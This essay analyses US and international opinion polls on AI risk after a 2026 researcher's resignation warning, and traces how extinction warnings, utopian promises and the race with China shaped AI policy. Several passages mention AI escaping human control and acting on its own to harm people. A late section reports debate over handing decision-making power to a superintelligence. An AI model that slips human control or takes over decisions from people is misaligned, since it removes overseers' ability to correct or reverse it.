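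Online advertising can reach large numbers of people outside a paid survey. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment with the protest group Extinction Rebellion that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. The researchers varied the wording and pictures of advertisements for local climate events to see which attracted people. A campaign about AI could compare warnings of extinction with warnings of job losses in the same way, and count how many people turned up in response to each.

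## What opinion polls show, before and after the warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, an extinction warning made in a resignation reached far more people than any of these experiments could recruit. Pollsters surveyed the public repeatedly over the following weeks, and some had asked the same questions before. The results clearly show that many Americans are worried about AI, but it is much harder to tell how much of that worry the warnings caused.

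### The resignation and the response

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought they cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. He also wrote that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report published by Fortune as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

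Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt". He had left two months before his stock options would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*), so he would have done better to wait if he had hoped to profit by making the company sound powerful.

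Other warnings came within days. Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety in place before it was too late. Dario Amodei published an essay in which he asked the leading American companies to slow down together, and Musk and Altman endorsed it. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

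The *New York Times* responded with a hopeful editorial that compared AI with nuclear weapons and argued that society can restrain a dangerous invention once it decides to. Mudd (2026), in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, replied that the hard part is getting a society to decide. Mudd draws on Anders's "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. People can picture nuclear war as a mushroom cloud, but they hear about losing control of a superintelligence in terms of probabilities and model behaviour. The promised future of cured diseases and cities in space is much easier to picture than that loss of control. If Mudd is right, people might tell a pollster that AI could end humanity and still not feel or do much about it.

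### What changed, and when

The comparison over the longest period comes from the polling company YouGov. In 2023, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives new figures of 61 per cent for liberals, a rise of 19 points, and 44 per cent for conservatives, almost unchanged.

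The new figures date from around the time of the resignation, and some or all of the interviews may have come before it. Even if they all came afterwards, the comparison with 2023 covers three years in which AI improved enormously and much else happened. There were also already warnings in 2023, when Altman, Amodei and many others signed the extinction statement in May. The mix of people who call themselves liberals may have changed too.

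Quinnipiac University's polls allow a comparison over a much shorter period. In March 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, against 53 per cent in September. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Quinnipiac released on 30 September, also found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but a single result can't show whether that concern had risen.

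The March poll questioned 1,397 adults by telephone between the 19th and the 23rd, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, as EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026) records. If the September sample was about as large, the margin on the difference between the two polls is:

√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points

A fall of two points is therefore indistinguishable from no change. The true change could be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three, which rules out a large general turn against AI between March and late September.

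Opinion of AI had worsened before September 2026, so Coxon did not cause that change. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported. People also used AI more over the same period. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* notes that the share who used it for research went from 37 per cent to more than half. Among young adults, worry was still rising and excitement still falling in late June, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026).

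But Quinnipiac's question about daily life is a poor way to measure any effect of an extinction warning, because a person can find a chatbot useful at work and also think that its successors may kill everyone. The flat result is compatible with a rise in fear of extinction, and it fits the experiments in which warnings mainly affected people's views about catastrophe. It does count against the idea that a frightening story about the future quickly worsens people's opinion of everything AI does.

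### Why the calendar can't settle it

If a pollster had asked the same question about extinction on 1 September and 30 September and found a rise of ten points, Coxon's posts would be only one possible cause. Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic had made a similar announcement, about a week apart. Both companies paused some of their evaluations. AI models were getting better, data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections, and some people were worried about their jobs.

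These causes also influenced one another. Coxon pointed to the progress he had seen, and the break-ins made warnings like his more believable and probably more newsworthy. Without the break-ins, the same posts might have reached far fewer people. A control group would help to separate the causes' effects, but by mid-September there can't have been many Americans who had heard about the incidents but not the warnings.

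Any rise in concern is also hard to attribute to a *narrative*. Someone who learned that the head of alignment science at Anthropic agreed with Coxon had learned a fact about expert opinion, and could reasonably have become more worried on that evidence alone, even if they paid no attention to the drama of a researcher walking out.

Pollsters could do somewhat better with a survey that was already running when the news broke. They could compare answers from the two days before the posts with answers from the two days after, since models and data centres would not have changed in between. With 1,000 people in each group, they could detect a change of more than about four percentage points. They would have to keep the period short, because Amodei's essay followed within days, and check that the two groups were similar kinds of people. This comparison would measure the immediate effect of the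 whole episode, including the news coverage and the colleagues' replies. It would be harder to establish whether the effect lasted, because other things would soon change too.

Several of the September polls can't be used even for a rough comparison of this kind. *Politico* surveyed people in September and published the results on the 16th, eight days after the resignation, so it may have questioned some of them before they could have heard of Coxon. The *Economist* and YouGov ran their poll from 18 to 21 September, well after the posts, so it shows only what people thought by then.

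### One public, many answers

The *Politico* poll of more than 2,000 adults found that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Seventeen per cent thought it almost certain that AI could wipe everyone out, and 22 per cent thought the risk very small or non-existent. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took these results as a sign that apocalyptic fear was high, but other polls suggest that "terrified" is inaccurate.

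| Question | Share | When |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity? | 44% | Before 2026 |
| Are you concerned that a technology will end the human race? | 41% | March 2026 |
| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% | 29 May–3 June 2026 |
| Is there at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity? | About 66% | September 2026 |
| Are you concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% | September 2026 |

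The table paraphrases the questions, and its first two results are from YouGov polls. Differences in wording probably explain much of the apparent fall in fear until June and its near tripling afterwards. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could reasonably be concerned about it, and might call the risk moderate given what is at stake, but wouldn't call it likely. Quinnipiac's question is the easiest to agree with, because it asks about something that *could potentially threaten* survival, and such a threat needn't kill anyone.

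The June figure also comes from registered voters rather than all adults. The March question, from a YouGov survey about technology in general, doesn't mention AI, so people may have been thinking of nuclear weapons when they answered it. In Britain, YouGov's daily question for 10 September 2026 asked whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". That question differs from the others because the answers depend on whether people consider a chance of, say, 1 per cent realistic or negligible.

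Answers also depend on how a poll presents a list of threats. In the first poll in the table, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, and a quarter of Americans said that an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to cause it. It is hard to believe that so many people expect this in any sense that affects their plans. Some people seem to answer such questions according to whether they can imagine the event. In the same poll, which let people rate each cause separately, 70 per cent thought nuclear weapons likely to end humanity. Only 55 per cent chose nuclear war in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which let people pick no more than three causes. The two polls differ in other ways, but a limit on choices would probably lower the figure.

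What people say they fear from AI also depends on whether a poll makes them choose between dangers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents. These findings are compatible, since people can worry about AI acting on its own and still worry more about humans misusing it.

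Support for a pause also depends on the alternatives offered, so both supporters and opponents of a pause could cite polls in their favour. Forty-eight per cent of *Politico*'s respondents agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing its development. When Quinnipiac offered four options, including a slowdown, 47 per cent chose to slow down and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop until somebody could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

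The widest gap between polls concerns the importance of AI as a political issue. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) discusses an early June survey of 3,008 registered voters, in which just 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. In late September, nearly two-thirds of registered voters told CNN that AI and data centres would be an extremely or very important factor in their vote for Congress, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026).

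Opinion may well have shifted over the summer, but probably not by that much. Voters can rate any number of issues as very important, but can name only two as their top two. CNN's question also covered data centres, which some voters oppose because one is planned near their home.

By Jain's numbers, 27 per cent of all voters thought extinction likely, and 25 per cent thought so without ranking AI among their top issues. That leaves about 2 per cent who thought extinction likely and also ranked AI among their top issues. So only about a third of the 6 per cent who ranked AI that highly thought it likely to end humanity. The others presumably had other concerns, such as work. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks.

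Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", which is one explanation. They might also think that nothing can be done, or that extinction is likely only in the distant future, or they may have ticked "likely" without much thought. The poll results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, though a follow-up question about when voters expected extinction would help.

Only 26 per cent of respondents to *Politico*'s poll thought AI leaders were warning of existential risks as a marketing stunt. Landymore concludes that the public is broadly "buying what AI leaders are saying". Yet 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3 per cent had a lot.

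These results are consistent if people can believe executives on this point without trusting them. A car maker's warning that its brakes might fail is more believable than a claim that they are perfect, whatever customers think of car makers. Many people may also have formed their opinion from the summer's break-ins. Either way, distrust of the companies seems to go with wanting rules for them, as 86 per cent supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

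### Where the hope went

Nearly all of these polls focus on fear, but pollsters who ask about benefits find plenty of optimism. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (July 2026), 45 per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35 per cent agreed that it would make life worse. Two months later, Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life and got nearly the opposite result, with 34 per cent expecting more good than harm. Respondents probably thought of cures when asked about science, and of customer-service bots and job applications when asked about day-to-day life.

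The Wisconsin survey also included a statement close to the utopian promise. Sixty-six per cent agreed that AI would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits", which is the central hope of transhumanism. But 59 per cent agreed that it would cross boundaries nobody should cross, and 70 per cent expected harmful unintended outcomes. The hopeful share and either of the fearful shares add up to well over 100 per cent, so many people must have agreed with both the hopeful statement and a fearful one. Cave and Dihal's pairs of hopes and fears fit this combination rather well, though some of the overlap may come from people's tendency to agree with any statement in a survey.

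CNN, by contrast, asked people which feeling was stronger. Three-quarters said that the rapid growth of AI left them more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited. Nearly nine in ten were more concerned than excited about AI surpassing human intelligence, the idea that excites Kurzweil most.

### A party divide that depends on the question

Fear of AI used to have little to do with party, and if anything Republicans were more worried. According to a Pew analysis reposted as prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, until the two were level in a June 2025 survey. In data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. Its full model, which included sex and spirituality, explained only 8 per cent of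 the variation in concern.

By March 2026, Democrats were nine points more likely than Republicans to worry that a technology would end the human race. The September polls mostly show a gap in the same direction, but its size varies a great deal:

| Statement | Left-leaning group | Right-leaning group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (June 2025) | 51% | 50% | 1 |
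| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (March 2026) | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity (September 2026) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| AI is advanced enough that we should pause development (September 2026) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity (September 2026) | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| The federal government has not done enough to regulate AI (September 2026) | 85% | 63% | 22 |
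| The risks of AI are very serious (September 2026) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The polls did not all compare the same groups. *Politico* compared people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 with people who voted for Trump, YouGov's long comparison used liberals and conservatives, and the other polls grouped people by party. The last row is from the poll YouGov ran with the *Economist*, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

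Even so, six in ten Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, and Trump voters were as likely as Harris voters to think it almost certain. Most Republicans wanted more federal regulation. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and concern crossed party lines. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64 per cent overall thought AI was moving too fast, and that slightly fewer than half considered competing with China, Trump's main reason for not slowing down, highly important.

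It is unclear why liberals' views changed. Voters often take their views from leaders they already support, and Trump's opposition to a slowdown gave his critics a reason to want one. Who gave the warnings may also matter, since AI executives had already convinced liberals more than conservatives in Engagious's focus groups. But if voters were only following their leaders, conservatives should have become less worried, and their level of worry didn't change. Perhaps the summer's events pushed everyone towards concern, while loyalty to the president offset this among conservatives. The polls are consistent with that explanation but don't test it.

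Neither party has clearly gained from the issue. In April, 51 per cent of voters told Fox News (2026) that Democrats would handle AI better and 46 per cent said Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. Ortutay and Sanders write that few Americans think either party has an advantage. The two results look different mainly because almost all of Fox's respondents chose a party.

### Outside the United States

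The British public, like American liberals, seems to have become more worried about AI. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same month, after what it called "a series of warnings" that week. Britain shares much of its news and fiction with the United States, so this is weak evidence about how the warnings spread between countries.

People in parts of Asia are much more hopeful about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, about 83 per cent of respondents in China and 80 per cent in Indonesia thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans.

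Ipsos surveyed people online, and in China and Indonesia such samples are more urban and better educated than the population. That could exaggerate the difference but is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points. Upbeat coverage in China's state-aligned media may contribute, as may many Chinese people's experience of new technology arriving along with rapidly rising incomes. But censorship and recent poverty are probably not the whole explanation, because South Korea's figure is low even though it is a rich democracy with a free press.

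These surveys covered AI products and daily life, not superintelligence, so people in a country with many keen AI users could still be quite frightened of extinction. In the YouGov poll that listed nine causes of extinction, 63 per cent of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them.

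## How the two stories have shaped policy

Public worry about AI doesn't automatically become law. In a December 2025 survey experiment across seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that people generally preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, while the American government was putting innovation ahead of safety. If the utopian promise or the extinction warning has shaped policy, it may have reached officials directly rather than through voters.

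### How a story could reach a law

In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer that then nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016) that the film led Reagan to ask his top general whether this could really happen. A week later, after consulting people who knew the real computers, the general told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed a directive on computer security.

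A story can also affect which experts officials consult. Officials who fear a machine that outwits its makers will consult the people who build such machines, while those worried about biased hiring software will want employment lawyers. A story can also supply an analogy that makes some remedies seem natural. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons tend to propose treaties and inspectors, and those who call it a race tend to propose subsidies and export controls.

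The scholar Sheila Jasanoff calls stories that have reached this stage *sociotechnical imaginaries*, which she defines as pictures of a desirable future that people share, act out in public and build into their institutions, and that they think science and technology can bring about. Other scholars extend the term to futures that people fear. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses it to compare three texts: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto and the research philosophy of DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded. The paper examines what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, how AI fits into the history of technology and how much choice people still have. It concludes that all three stories narrow the options. People who warn of extinction want central control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critics of present harms come to see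 reform as futile.

The last charge seems inconsistent with Oldenburg and Papyshev's own remark that these critics favour regulation and influenced the European Union's AI Act. A bigger problem is that they examine three texts and no decisions. By Jasanoff's definition, a manifesto isn't an imaginary until institutions adopt it. They also describe a study by Bareis and Katzenbach that comes closer to examining decisions, because it looked at government documents. China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive and concluded that the state had to act. Promises then attracted investment, which created pressure to keep them.

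Even an official document can use a story to justify what ministers already wanted, but dates and drafts help show whether the story influenced the policy. It probably did if officials changed their plans after hearing it, cited it, and adopted a measure that makes little sense without it. If the policy was already under way, or ordinary motives fully explain it, the story probably served only as justification.

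### Superhuman machines in a nanotechnology law

In 2010 Geraci argued that Apocalyptic AI had begun to influence policy in Washington. His evidence mostly concerns nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, which Kurzweil expected to help bring about the singularity.

Geraci starts with a series of conferences on "converging technologies", meaning nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored the first in 2001, and two foundation officials, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, edited the resulting report. The New Atlantis' *Carried Away with Convergence* quotes the report's openly utopian prediction that the century could end in "world peace, universal prosperity" and greater compassion. CNET noted that the report took Kurzweil seriously and described "personality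 uploads that make death itself ambiguous". Bainbridge later helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that hopes to make mind uploading possible.

People who hoped for something close to Apocalyptic AI held government jobs and used public money to spread the idea. But their conference report could only make recommendations, and Geraci names no programme that resulted from it.

His strongest case is the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which requires the national nanotechnology programme to consider ethical and social concerns, including "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The act also orders a one-time study of responsible development, covering machines that copy themselves and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI.

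Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat who was worried about intelligent machines, sponsored the amendment on "nonhuman intelligence", according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003). He called nanotechnology "every bit as explosive as nuclear technology". At a hearing that April, Sherman asked the witnesses when AI would surpass human intelligence, according to the House Science Committee's summary, *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). Their answers ranged from 25 to 45 years, or 2028 to 2048. The political scientist Langdon Winner added that he hoped it would never happen.

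Kurzweil, also a witness, replied that the aim was to enhance people, not to create a successor species. In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, he rejected Joy's call for relinquishment and spoke of a "moral imperative" to continue. The argument between Joy and Kurzweil had reached Congress within three years, and the clause on superhuman AI reflects Joy's fears more than Kurzweil's hopes. Sherman kept up the subject, giving a 2007 speech called "Engineered Intelligence: Creating a Successor Species", which his office published as *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence*.

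Fiction played a part too. *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) describes the committee debating "grey goo", the idea of tiny robots that reproduce out of control, as in Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*. Sherman and a colleague wanted to reserve 5 per cent of the research money for studying nanotechnology's effects on society, the same share as in the Human Genome Project. Even Kurzweil supported that figure. The committee accepted the wording about superhuman intelligence, which required almost no spending, but voted down the 5 per cent, which would have bound the government.

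The study that Congress ordered, the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), did not emphasize AI either. Its analysis of responsible development focuses on health, safety and the environment, including what carbon nanotubes do to the lungs of mice and rats. The committee acknowledged that ethical and social concerns were "not a central issue" in its deliberations.

Geraci also says that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology. Figures from Roco (2003) make this doubtful:

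| Fiscal year | US government spending on nanotechnology research ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 270 |
| 2001 | 465 |
| 2002 | 697 |
| 2003 | 774 |
| 2004 (requested) | 849 |

Spending had nearly tripled before the act passed. Geraci may have been thinking of the sums in the act, which authorised $1,024 million for five agencies in 2008, almost twice the $544 million that the government had requested for the same agencies in 2004. But Congress has to vote separately to provide the money it authorises, and members gave more ordinary reasons for wanting to spend it. AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) reports that they cited a forecast of a trillion-dollar market by 2015 and worried about falling behind Japan, South Korea and Europe. Mike Honda, who had introduced the bill with the committee's chairman, said that "the U.S. must be first across the finish line". The House passed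 the bill by 405 votes to 19.

Geraci's third document, the Joint Economic Committee's *Nanotechnology* (2007), doesn't support him. He writes that this congressional study considered nanotechnology hugely important *because* a singularity might happen, but the sentence he quotes begins "Whether or not one believes in the Singularity". The study cites Kurzweil and lists the singularity as a possible last stage of development, from 2020 onwards. But it argues in the next few lines that daily life will change much more slowly than science, since companies took more than a decade to reorganise around computers. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made much the same argument about AI.

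### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

Twenty years after the nanotechnology act, the extinction warning had a much clearer effect, this time in Britain. In March 2023 the British government published a plan to regulate AI lightly that mentioned existential risk only in passing. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. All three signed the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety released on 30 May. About a week later Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. In a speech that October he quoted the statement and announced a public institute to test advanced AI models.

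Other leaders treated the signatories as the experts to listen to. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in June 2023 that the loudest warnings were coming from the developers, and that the world had to take them seriously. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address in September.

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked during the war. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also backed an international scientific report on the risks, and several companies agreed to let governments test their models.

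Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in technology after it left the European Union, and in April he had already promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, so he might have held a technology summit anyway. But without the warnings, it is hard to see why he would have devoted it to the dangers of models that nobody had built yet, or created an institute to look for those dangers. Of all the cases here, this is the best evidence that the extinction warning changed what a government did. The effect was limited, because Sunak said he would not rush to regulate, and the companies' promises were voluntary.

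Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful new models to give the government their safety test results. Bruce Reed, a senior White House aide, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which the villain is a rogue AI, and would have found plenty to worry about in it if he hadn't been worried already. But the film came out in July, and the White House had called in the heads of the leading AI companies in May, so at most it made Biden more interested in work his staff were already doing.

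### Opportunity in Paris and the race with China

Fifteen months after Bletchley, the focus had shifted from safety to economic opportunity. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to promote €109 billion of investment in French AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. A few days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

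The promise that politicians made in Paris was much more modest than the utopian one. Vance spoke of more productive workers and denied that AI would replace people. Nobody needed to believe in the end of disease or death to want the investment. Donald Trump had returned to office in January, intent on cutting regulation, and revoked Biden's order on his first day. On the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. Politicians called the change of policy "opportunity", but the election, the desire for investment and the competition explain it well enough without supposing that the utopian promise had beaten the extinction warning.

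The idea of a race with China has probably shaped more American policy than the utopian promise or the extinction warning. In October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the United States restricted the export of advanced chips to China. A few weeks earlier, the president's national security adviser had said that America needed "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. In November 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI first. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and in September 2026 Trump cited China as his reason for opposing a slowdown. By Jasanoff's definition, the race is the clearest American imaginary about AI, because officials have written it into export rules and national plans.

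The race isn't only a story. Chinese companies do compete with American ones, and AI has military uses. But calling it a race assumes that winning is worth something. Suppose that two countries can each either race or stop, and compare the outcomes for one of them:

| | Its rival stops | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *If the race story is right:* it races | Best | Third best |
| it stops | Second best | Worst |
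| *If the extinction warning is right:* it races | Disaster | Disaster |
| it stops | Best | Disaster |

If the race story is right, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Stopping is never worse than racing if the extinction warning is right, because there is no prize for coming first. Each country then mainly needs a way to check that the other has really stopped. Most officials presumably believe something in between, such as a valuable prize with some chance of disaster, and their choice should depend on how large they think that chance is. An official who simply calls it a race is treating that chance as close to zero, perhaps without noticing.

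The extinction warning and the case for racing can also support each other. Someone who expects a dangerous technology to arrive anyway may want the more careful country to get it first, and may favour chip controls because a bigger lead leaves more time for safety. Amodei argues roughly this. The warning can then become a reason to go faster, and Seymour accuses the companies of using it that way.

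### The Antichrist and the Pope

Most officials who talk about the end of the world avoid religious language, but Peter Thiel and Pope Leo XIV have both used it openly to discuss AI. They disagree about what governments should do.

Thiel is an investor who co-founded Palantir, a company that sells data analysis to governments. In the autumn of 2025 he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, and newspapers obtained recordings. He argued that the Antichrist would gain power by talking constantly about the end of the world and offering "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Frightened people would then accept a world government that stopped science. Thiel named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the sort of person he meant. He cast people who want to stop superintelligence as the Antichrist, a role Thelot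 had given to the superintelligence itself.

Without the theology, this is a familiar and fairly good objection to a global ban. A treaty strong enough to stop AI everywhere would need inspectors with great powers that somebody could abuse. People who worry about existential risk should take this seriously, since a tyranny that nobody can remove is one of the outcomes they fear. The Antichrist adds only the suggestion that people who propose safeguards are serving evil.

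Thiel's lectures probably did not affect American policy. He had paid for much of Vance's 2022 Senate campaign, so he had a way to influence the White House. But Vance spoke in Paris seven months before the lectures, and the administration had many other reasons to oppose regulation.

Soon after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV said he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had defended workers during the industrial revolution, and the new pope saw AI as another such revolution. He made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, as Il Post reported in *Un'enciclica sulle intelligenze artificiali* (May 2026). Giraud's *Beyond Anti-Modernism and Techno-Optimism* places the encyclical in older papal traditions.

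Journalists have fitted Pope Leo XIV into the familiar stories about AI. The headline of Crux's *In the AI revolution, Leo XIV wants a third way* (2026) placed that third way between *Terminator* and *Wall-E*. The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026) mentions an apocalypse in its headline, but the summary beneath it is about autonomous warfare, automation and human dignity. Those are mostly present or near-term concerns, and Leo's remedy, binding international rules, is secular.

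Leo's position predates the alarm of September 2026. He was talking about an AI pause "long before this recent pandemonium", according to Wysocki (2026) in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*. Cummins (2026) observes in *How I Learned to Fear AI* that the encyclical has less force than a papal bull and that Leo made his case "with words and words alone". He can bring the subject to the attention of more than a billion Catholics, but it is hard to name a law that any government has changed because of him.

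### Autumn 2026

After Coxon resigned, the *New York Times* published its editorial comparing AI with nuclear weapons under the title "Humanity Has Avoided Apocalypse Before. Let's Do It Again." Mudd doubts that everyone wants to avoid apocalypse. She argues that some of the people building AI see catastrophe as a possible route to something greater, and may consider moving too slowly the greatest danger.

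The nuclear analogy makes inspection look like the obvious remedy, because uranium is hard to enrich and inspectors can measure it. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to count chips. But a trained model is a file, and anyone who steals it can copy it. The history is less comforting than the editorial's title suggests, because governments did not agree on the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons until 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. The same history can also support the opposite policy, as it did for the commission that wanted a new Manhattan Project.

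By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm other people through unintended actions. Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill, by contrast, sets no binding federal safety standards.

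Most of these measures would suit any hazardous product, and the Hugging Face break-in gave legislators a reason for them unrelated to extinction. That reason doesn't explain as well a provision of the SAFE AI Act that would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Nobody regulates cars or medicines by limiting how fast they improve. Such limits make sense mainly if machines might soon improve faster than people can react, which is Good's argument of 1965. The ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar want comes from the same argument. So the extinction warning has probably influenced what some legislators propose, but Congress has not passed any of these bills.

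**The United Nations.** On 23 November Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). He had already taken up the developers' warnings in 2023, so the events of September can't explain his general position, though they may explain the deadline. Two weeks before Guterres spoke, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its title uses the word "safety", which Vance had dismissed in Paris, but it has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

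The last dispute of the autumn was about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to a superintelligence. In *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026), Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this and, in many cases, should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, argued for keeping people in charge. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to give up human free will, as Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), and Axios stood by its story.

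The promise and the warning are closely linked in this argument. A machine that governed wisely might end a great deal of misery, but people might be unable to remove one that governed badly. Altman and Wang also run competing AI efforts, so they had a commercial reason to look like defenders of humanity.

The dispute has not produced any rules, and talk of surrendering free will made it harder to see what a rule should cover. Amodei distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. That distinction is a useful start, but many cases fall in between, such as AI that decides who gets a loan or which targets an army attacks. Legislators need to determine which of these decisions require a person who can understand and reverse them.

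### Did attention to extinction cost present-harm work anything?

The experiments on headlines could measure effects only on readers. Finding out whether extinction warnings distract institutions requires looking at budgets, staff and laws.

The Bletchley summit offers some evidence that the two stories have shaped policy. Three of its four discussions of risk were about dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and only one was about threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The British government explained that other international bodies and national laws were already dealing with bias and misinformation. More than 100 organisations and individuals complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

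Critics also pointed to the funding of congressional staff. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, was funding a programme that paid for AI advisers in congressional offices. These advisers cost Congress nothing, so they did not necessarily displace anyone, but they could still influence which AI problems their offices worked on.

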